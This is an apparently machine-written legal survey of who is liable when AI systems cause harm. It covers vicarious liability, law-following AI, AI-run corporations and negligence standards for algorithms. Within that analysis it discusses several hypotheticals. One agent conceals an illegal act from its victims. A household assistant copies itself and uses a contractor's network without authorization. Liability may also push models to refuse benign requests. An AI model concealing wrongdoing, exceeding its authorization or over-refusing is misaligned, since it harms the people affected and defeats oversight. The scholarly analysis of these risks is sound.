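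But strict liability alone does not make a firm waste money on precautions, though penalties that exceed the harm can. Suppose the firm in the example could buy a second audit that costs 12 and cuts the harm from 10 to 2. If the firm pays exactly for the harm, it will refuse the audit, which would save it only 8. If fines or punitive damages double what it pays, the audit would save it 16, so it will spend 12 to prevent 8 of harm. The firm would also overspend if courts often blamed it for harm it did not cause.

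A more serious difficulty arises if the algorithm benefits people outside the firm. Suppose the audited algorithm causes harm of 20 instead of 10, which brings its total cost to 125, but also saves outsiders 15. Society would be better off with the algorithm, at a net cost of 110, than with the worker, at 120. But a firm that pays for all the harm and receives none of the outside benefit will keep the worker, because the algorithm would cost it 125 rather than 120.

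Ramakrishnan thinks this is a strong reason not to impose strict liability on AI developers. He gives the example of a user who asks a model for code that could be used to injure someone. A developer that is strictly liable for misuse will want the model to refuse, even if the user probably has a harmless and useful purpose. In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell would combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with just as much reason to withhold the code, and that a subsidy precise enough to change this would take great expertise to administer. The history of vaccines gives the concern some support. Ramakrishnan cites Nora Freeman Engstrom's account that research flourished and several new vaccines won approval after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability.

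These arguments apply mainly to suppliers of general-purpose models. A bank already captures much of the value of its lending software through savings and interest. Diamantis would also put some or all of the fault for deliberate misuse on the user. Human employees produce benefits for outsiders too, yet their employers are strictly liable for their wrongs. If that liability is too heavy, lawmakers could reduce it for both employees and algorithms, because reducing it only for algorithms would restore the incentive to automate.

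### AI systems that follow the law

*Law-Following AI 4* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2022) argues that requiring AI systems themselves to obey the law would work better than vicarious liability. If an AI agent tries to benefit a particular person or firm, holding that person or firm liable can influence the agent, because a lawsuit would hurt them. But a sufficiently intelligent agent may benefit a firm more by hiding an offense than by not committing it. Suppose an illegal act would earn the firm 30 and cause harm of 50, and the agent can prevent victims from tracing four-fifths of that harm. The expected damages are only 10, so the agent goes ahead. An agent designed to follow the law would refuse, because the act would be illegal even if it were hidden.

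O'Keefe also points out that a human employee is personally liable alongside the employer, so an AI agent whose firm alone is liable faces fewer constraints than a person would. The argument he finds most decisive is that the agent can't predict the firm's liability without first working out whether its act would break the law. If it can do that, having it obey the law directly is simpler, and it then gains nothing by evasion.

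This is a good argument against relying on an agent to calculate its firm's liability, but the labor model does not need it to. Liability also gives the people who build, buy and supervise software a reason to choose systems that obey the law and to check that they do, even when the software is a credit-scoring program that cannot reason about law. The rule-checking software on Diamantis's list of precautions is a simple version of the same idea. If a supposedly law-following system breaks the law, someone still has to compensate the victim.

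O'Keefe's approach has a clear advantage when a firm cannot pay for the harm its agents cause. The firm with assets of 1,000 has little reason to worry about the last 4,000 in damages from a disaster, but a regulator could forbid it to use an agent that had not passed a test of lawful behavior. O'Keefe grants that incentives for people and firms to constrain their AI agents seem important, but he doubts they would be effective and expects a direct requirement to do better even if they were.

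### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Each of its official acts would require a secure digital certificate, so that a court could trace the act to the A-corp and its owners. An A-corp that committed a tort would risk losing its own assets, so the AI agents running it would have something of their own to lose. The owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

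The proposal rests on the idea that AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. Agents running an A-corp would want to protect its assets, so they would avoid lawsuits and share control only with agents that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues do not assume that the agents are conscious. They think holding only humans liable is insufficient because agents already make many decisions that no human reviews.

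Their opening story also shows a practical problem for the labor model. A household's AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection, and the copies work with other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without authorization, and no one can establish which agent approved it. Under the labor model, a court would have to identify the algorithm before it could ask which firm controlled it. Digital certificates would help the court identify the algorithm even if the law never made A-corps liable.

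However, an A-corp could leave victims uncompensated, just as a thinly funded subsidiary could. If it owns 1,000, it cannot pay for a disaster that causes 5,000 in harm, and the victim can recover from the owners only by showing that they could reasonably have prevented it. The owners who skipped the audit in the example would probably be liable, since the audit would have cost 15 and prevented 40 of expected harm, but the victim would have to discover and prove this. Diamantis's rule makes an existing company liable however careful it was, and it works for algorithms that have no goals or assets to protect. It also avoids creating a new kind of legal person, a step Diamantis has long opposed.

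The A-corp proposal becomes more useful as agents work for longer with less supervision, because Diamantis's rule encourages care only to the extent that a firm can still affect what its algorithm does. Once the firm can no longer control an agent in practice, making the firm pay will not make that agent more careful, though it may compensate the victim and make other firms reluctant to release similar agents.

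## Whether courts could apply the model, and whether they need it

An employer is normally liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a wrong, such as careless driving. Driving software has no duty to take care, because only persons have legal duties, and it has no mind, so it cannot intend anything. A court could therefore agree that a company employed an algorithm and still find that the algorithm committed no wrong for which the company could be liable.

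### The missing wrong

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, conclude that respondeat superior does not apply to AI because an AI system is not a person and so can be neither an employee nor an agent. They cite the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which defines agency as a relationship between two persons. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes more of the definition, which also requires the agent to consent to act for the principal, and software cannot consent.

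Mukherjee and Chang also doubt that a company has enough control over a system that keeps changing. In their example, an AI agent that screens job applicants starts to discriminate as it adapts. Because no company policy called for this and no employee intended it, the company may escape liability for the harm while profiting from the agent. They also note that American law already holds employers liable when hiring software has a disparate impact, even if a vendor built it. That makes the example less troubling, but their reasoning would still apply to wrongs that require intent.

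The labor model uses a fiction to avoid the definition of agency. In the Duke article, Diamantis would make the corporation liable "just as if the algorithm were a human employee." A court would imagine a person doing what the algorithm did and ask whether that person would have committed a wrong. The court would not have to find that the algorithm consented or owed anyone a duty.

Control is also less of a problem for Diamantis, because he looks for powers to modify, override or shut down an algorithm, and a firm can have these even when no one can predict the system's next decision. But the powers may be of little use in practice, because the firm may have time to review almost none of the system's decisions. Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

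The 2021 article suggests another answer. Corporations have duties, so if the algorithm's act is the corporation's own act, a court can ask whether the corporation broke one. But the court must decide which act to judge. If it judges the driving, the company loses whenever its car hits a pedestrian whom a careful driver would have avoided. If it judges the design and testing, a company that tested thoroughly wins, and the victim still has no remedy against it.

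Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, treats the machine as the wrongdoer. Huberman sees tort law as a system of corrective justice, in which defendants must repair a loss only if their wrongful act caused it. On the usual analysis, an injury from a machine's unforeseeable behavior resembles an injury from a natural event. Strict liability for explosives and wild animals does not help, because it covers exceptionally dangerous activities, and replacing human drivers with machines may make roads safer.

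Huberman would therefore classify autonomous machines as "pure legal agents," which can act for someone else without being legal persons. Whoever deploys a machine would be liable for the tortious harm it causes in the course of deployment, much as an employer is liable for wrongs within the scope of employment. The proposal is plausible for negligence, which depends on outward conduct rather than on whether the defendant was a bad person. It also covers individuals who deploy machines, whereas the labor model covers only corporations. But courts would have to recognize a new kind of legal entity, while Diamantis's fiction applies only for purposes of liability.

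### A standard of care for algorithms

All of these answers need a way to tell careless conduct by a machine from bad luck. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) thinks that comparing AI with a reasonable person would set too low a standard, since AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible because too few similar systems exist. He would instead consider an algorithm negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing.

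Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans drive 900 million miles and cause 4 injuries per million miles, while AI systems drive 100 million miles and cause 2 per million. Together they cause 3,800 injuries over a billion miles, or 3.8 per million. A system that causes 3.5 per million is below that average, so it passes. If AI systems later drive half of the miles at the same rates, the average falls to 3.0, and the same system becomes negligent even though it hasn't changed and is still safer than the average human driver. Diamantis wants the standard to rise like this as algorithms improve.

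This injury-rate test fills the gap in the labor model fairly well, because a court can calculate an injury rate without finding a duty, a mind or a faulty line of code. *Reasonable AI* rejects strict corporate liability for every injury that AI causes, which is consistent with the labor model, because the model requires a wrong before the firm has to pay. The firm would be strictly liable only once its algorithm had failed the test.

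The two proposals are not fully consistent. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* (2024), Diamantis said that a firm would escape liability if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided the AI caused fewer accidents than the baseline. But a human driver who runs a red light is negligent even if her record is spotless, and her employer pays, whereas the victim gets nothing if software with a good record does the same. This restores some of automation's advantage over employment, although only for software that is safer than average.

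The standard also treats firms on either side of the line very differently. A firm whose system causes 3.9 injuries per million miles would pay for all of its accidents, presumably including those that no driver could have avoided, while a firm at 3.5 would pay for none. The second firm would have no financial reason to buy a cheap repair that cut its rate to 1, except to prepare for a stricter baseline later.

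Courts would also need enough data to estimate injury rates. The United States has a little over one traffic death per hundred million miles driven, so Uber's test cars could not have driven far enough to reveal their true fatality rate before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg. People also disagree about which rejected loan applications count as injuries, whereas nearly everyone can recognize a collision.

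### Crimes that require knowledge or purpose

Neither Huberman's theory nor an injury rate helps a prosecutor who has to prove what a company knew or intended. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime* (2021), Diamantis says the prosecutor in the Herzberg case reportedly declined to charge Uber because no individual employee had the mental state that manslaughter requires. Even the traffic misdemeanor he thinks Uber arguably committed required "reckless disregard for the safety of persons," according to a footnote in the 2021 article.

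His answer comes from *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis 2016), where he proposes that juries view a company as a whole and infer its mental state from the circumstances and its other acts, as they do with people. The 2020 article extends this to software, so nobody has to determine what the algorithm was thinking. In Diamantis's summary, a corporation that uses algorithms in employees' roles should have the same mental states as one that behaves the same way through employees.

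This works well for some kinds of insider trading. Suppose a fund's trading system can read confidential merger documents and repeatedly buys target companies' shares the day before a merger is announced. A jury would readily infer that human traders with the same access and record knew about the mergers, so it could infer that the fund knew too. Harder cases would depend on how reliably a company's systems can find and use the information they store. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes formal metrics for this kind of corporate knowledge.

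The approach works less well for price-fixing, one of Diamantis's main examples. Human managers who simply watch and match each other's prices have not made the agreement that the law requires, so if two pricing systems do the same and are treated like employees, neither company has broken the law.

A more basic objection is that a pattern of algorithmic behavior, unlike a pattern of human behavior, isn't evidence of a mind, because there is no mind behind it. Diamantis could reply that corporations have never had minds either. The 2021 article points out that the law once treated corporations as unable to act outside their chartered purposes or to have criminal thoughts, and later dropped both limits. The law decides what counts as a corporation's knowledge or intent.

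Courts may still hesitate to make the change on their own in criminal cases. In 1909, the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for its employees' crimes under a statute that expressly attributed employees' acts to the railroad. Criminal statutes do not generally attribute software's acts to corporations expressly, and courts resolve serious doubts about such statutes in the defendant's favor.

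Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, would mostly avoid the search for intent. They would have the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, they would require those who design, maintain and use AI to act reasonably. They reason that the law often requires a guilty mind to protect human liberty, and a language model has no liberty to protect. For example, public figures suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak, but a language model will not censor itself out of fear.

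The effect in civil cases can be stricter than equal treatment. A politician could sue a newspaper more easily if it replaced a reporter with a language model, because proving carelessness would be enough. Winning might still be difficult. Ayres and Balkin compare the language model to a badly designed product, and mention Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely reported that a lawsuit had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown negligence.

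For crimes of intent, Ayres and Balkin's proposal weakens the intent requirement too much. A company that carelessly let its trading system read confidential files would be guilty of the same offense as one that told its traders to use them. Diamantis's 2020 approach is better here because prosecutors would still have to point to conduct from which a jury would infer knowledge or purpose if the company were staffed by people. Ayres and Balkin's presumption also covers only foreseeable consequences, so it would miss some of the surprising behavior that led Diamantis to look for a new rule.

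### What existing law already covers

Courts may not need the labor model if existing law can be adapted. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that scholars exaggerate how far AI upsets tort law, and that AI is economically mostly like other products. Plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an AI system caused their injury, but patients who sue their doctors often have the same trouble, because no one can be sure that better treatment would have helped. Courts have found ways to deal with that uncertainty. Herbosch would make targeted changes for very complex or opaque systems and for those whose benefits go largely to outsiders.

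One suggestion is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the product's intended design. American law is strictest about these defects. A seller is liable for them even if it took every possible precaution, while a plaintiff who challenges the design itself usually has to show that a reasonable alternative was available. The suggestion works well if a supplier accidentally leaves night-time images out of a driving system's data. It is less convincing if a lender trains a model on its own past decisions and the model learns the prejudices of its former loan officers, because the lender built the model exactly as planned.

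Products liability also reaches more victims than Diamantis suggests. In 1969, California's Supreme Court allowed bystanders to sue, and most states now do the same. A pedestrian like Herzberg might have a claim, at least if the car was a product that someone had sold. Uber's test car was still in development, so Diamantis's objection about software that a firm builds for its own use still applies. Herbosch's argument concerns tort law, so it doesn't help a prosecutor.

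*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a company can be liable under ordinary negligence law for what its chatbot says. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

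The tribunal did not need to treat the chatbot as an employee, because it held the airline responsible for everything on its website. But it also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could have used that as a defense. Under the labor model it would have no such defense, just as it has none when a human agent carelessly gives a wrong answer. The decision does not bind other courts, and because it concerns a customer who relied on a statement, it would do little to help a pedestrian or a rejected borrower.

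In July 2026 the law firm Jones Walker asked in a client note, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), whether a company could avoid civil liability by saying that the machine acted on its own. In California, Assembly Bill 316 has barred that defense since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that no one could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. The plaintiff also still needs a legal claim, and a company that was careful does not need the autonomy defense against a negligence claim.

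The defense of unforeseeability may be weaker than it looks. Blycha and colleagues point out that foreseeability in negligence law depends on whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions have put companies on notice, so in their view an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. This narrows Diamantis's gap, but a plaintiff must still identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. In a case filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, California alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state is challenging the company's own conduct, so it does not have to show that a model committed a wrong.

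The European Union has gone further for physical injuries. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they judge whether it is defective, and they can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also covers a company that develops a product for its own use, which addresses one of Diamantis's main complaints about American law.

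But the directive allows compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and certain damage to property and data. Its recitals state that discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under it, so a rejected borrower or an overcharged shopper would need another law. The directive also creates no crimes, and it focuses on manufacturers and sellers, so a bank that merely uses a vendor's lending software would usually fall outside it.

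How much the labor model is needed therefore depends heavily on the harm. It would add little for a European injured by a defective car, or for an American job applicant who can bring a disparate-impact claim. It would add more where a careful company's software does something that would be wrongful if an employee did it, and most where the law requires knowledge or purpose.

### Diamantis's criteria for vicarious liability

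In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis sets out criteria for any rule that holds someone else liable for harm an algorithm causes. The rule should lead to good outcomes, have a realistic chance of adoption and advance programming values such as explainability. He hopes such a rule would give developers and deployers efficient incentives and treat victims justly. He finds that most available models fail.

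The labor model could still pass under that verdict. But Diamantis published the essay months after the Duke article and still ended it by looking for "a more promising alternative."

By the same criteria, the rival proposals have different weaknesses. Mukherjee and Chang would replace the search for causes with strict liability for enterprises, or with no-fault schemes for particular sectors. This would compensate more victims than a rule that requires a wrong, but legislatures would probably have to set up the no-fault schemes, and Diamantis believes that strict liability slows innovation. Huberman's theory requires courts to accept agents that are not persons. Courts could more easily adopt the familiar standards that Ayres and Balkin use, but where those standards require only reasonable care, a victim may recover nothing if everyone was careful.

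The argument that the labor model produces good outcomes is strongest when the same conduct by a human employee would clearly have been wrongful, because the firm then has to pay however careful it was. A plaintiff has to show what the algorithm did and which firm controlled and benefited from it, but not why the algorithm did it. This helps victims, but it also removes one reason for firms to build systems that people can understand.

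Judges could apply the labor model in civil cases without a new statute, which helps its chances of adoption. But the best standard of care Diamantis has offered for algorithms would probably need legislation. He told Corporate Crime Reporter that he expected the states, which collect much of the necessary data, to pass it. Until they do, a judge applying the model to a crash would have to ask what a careful human driver would have done, a standard Diamantis considers too low.
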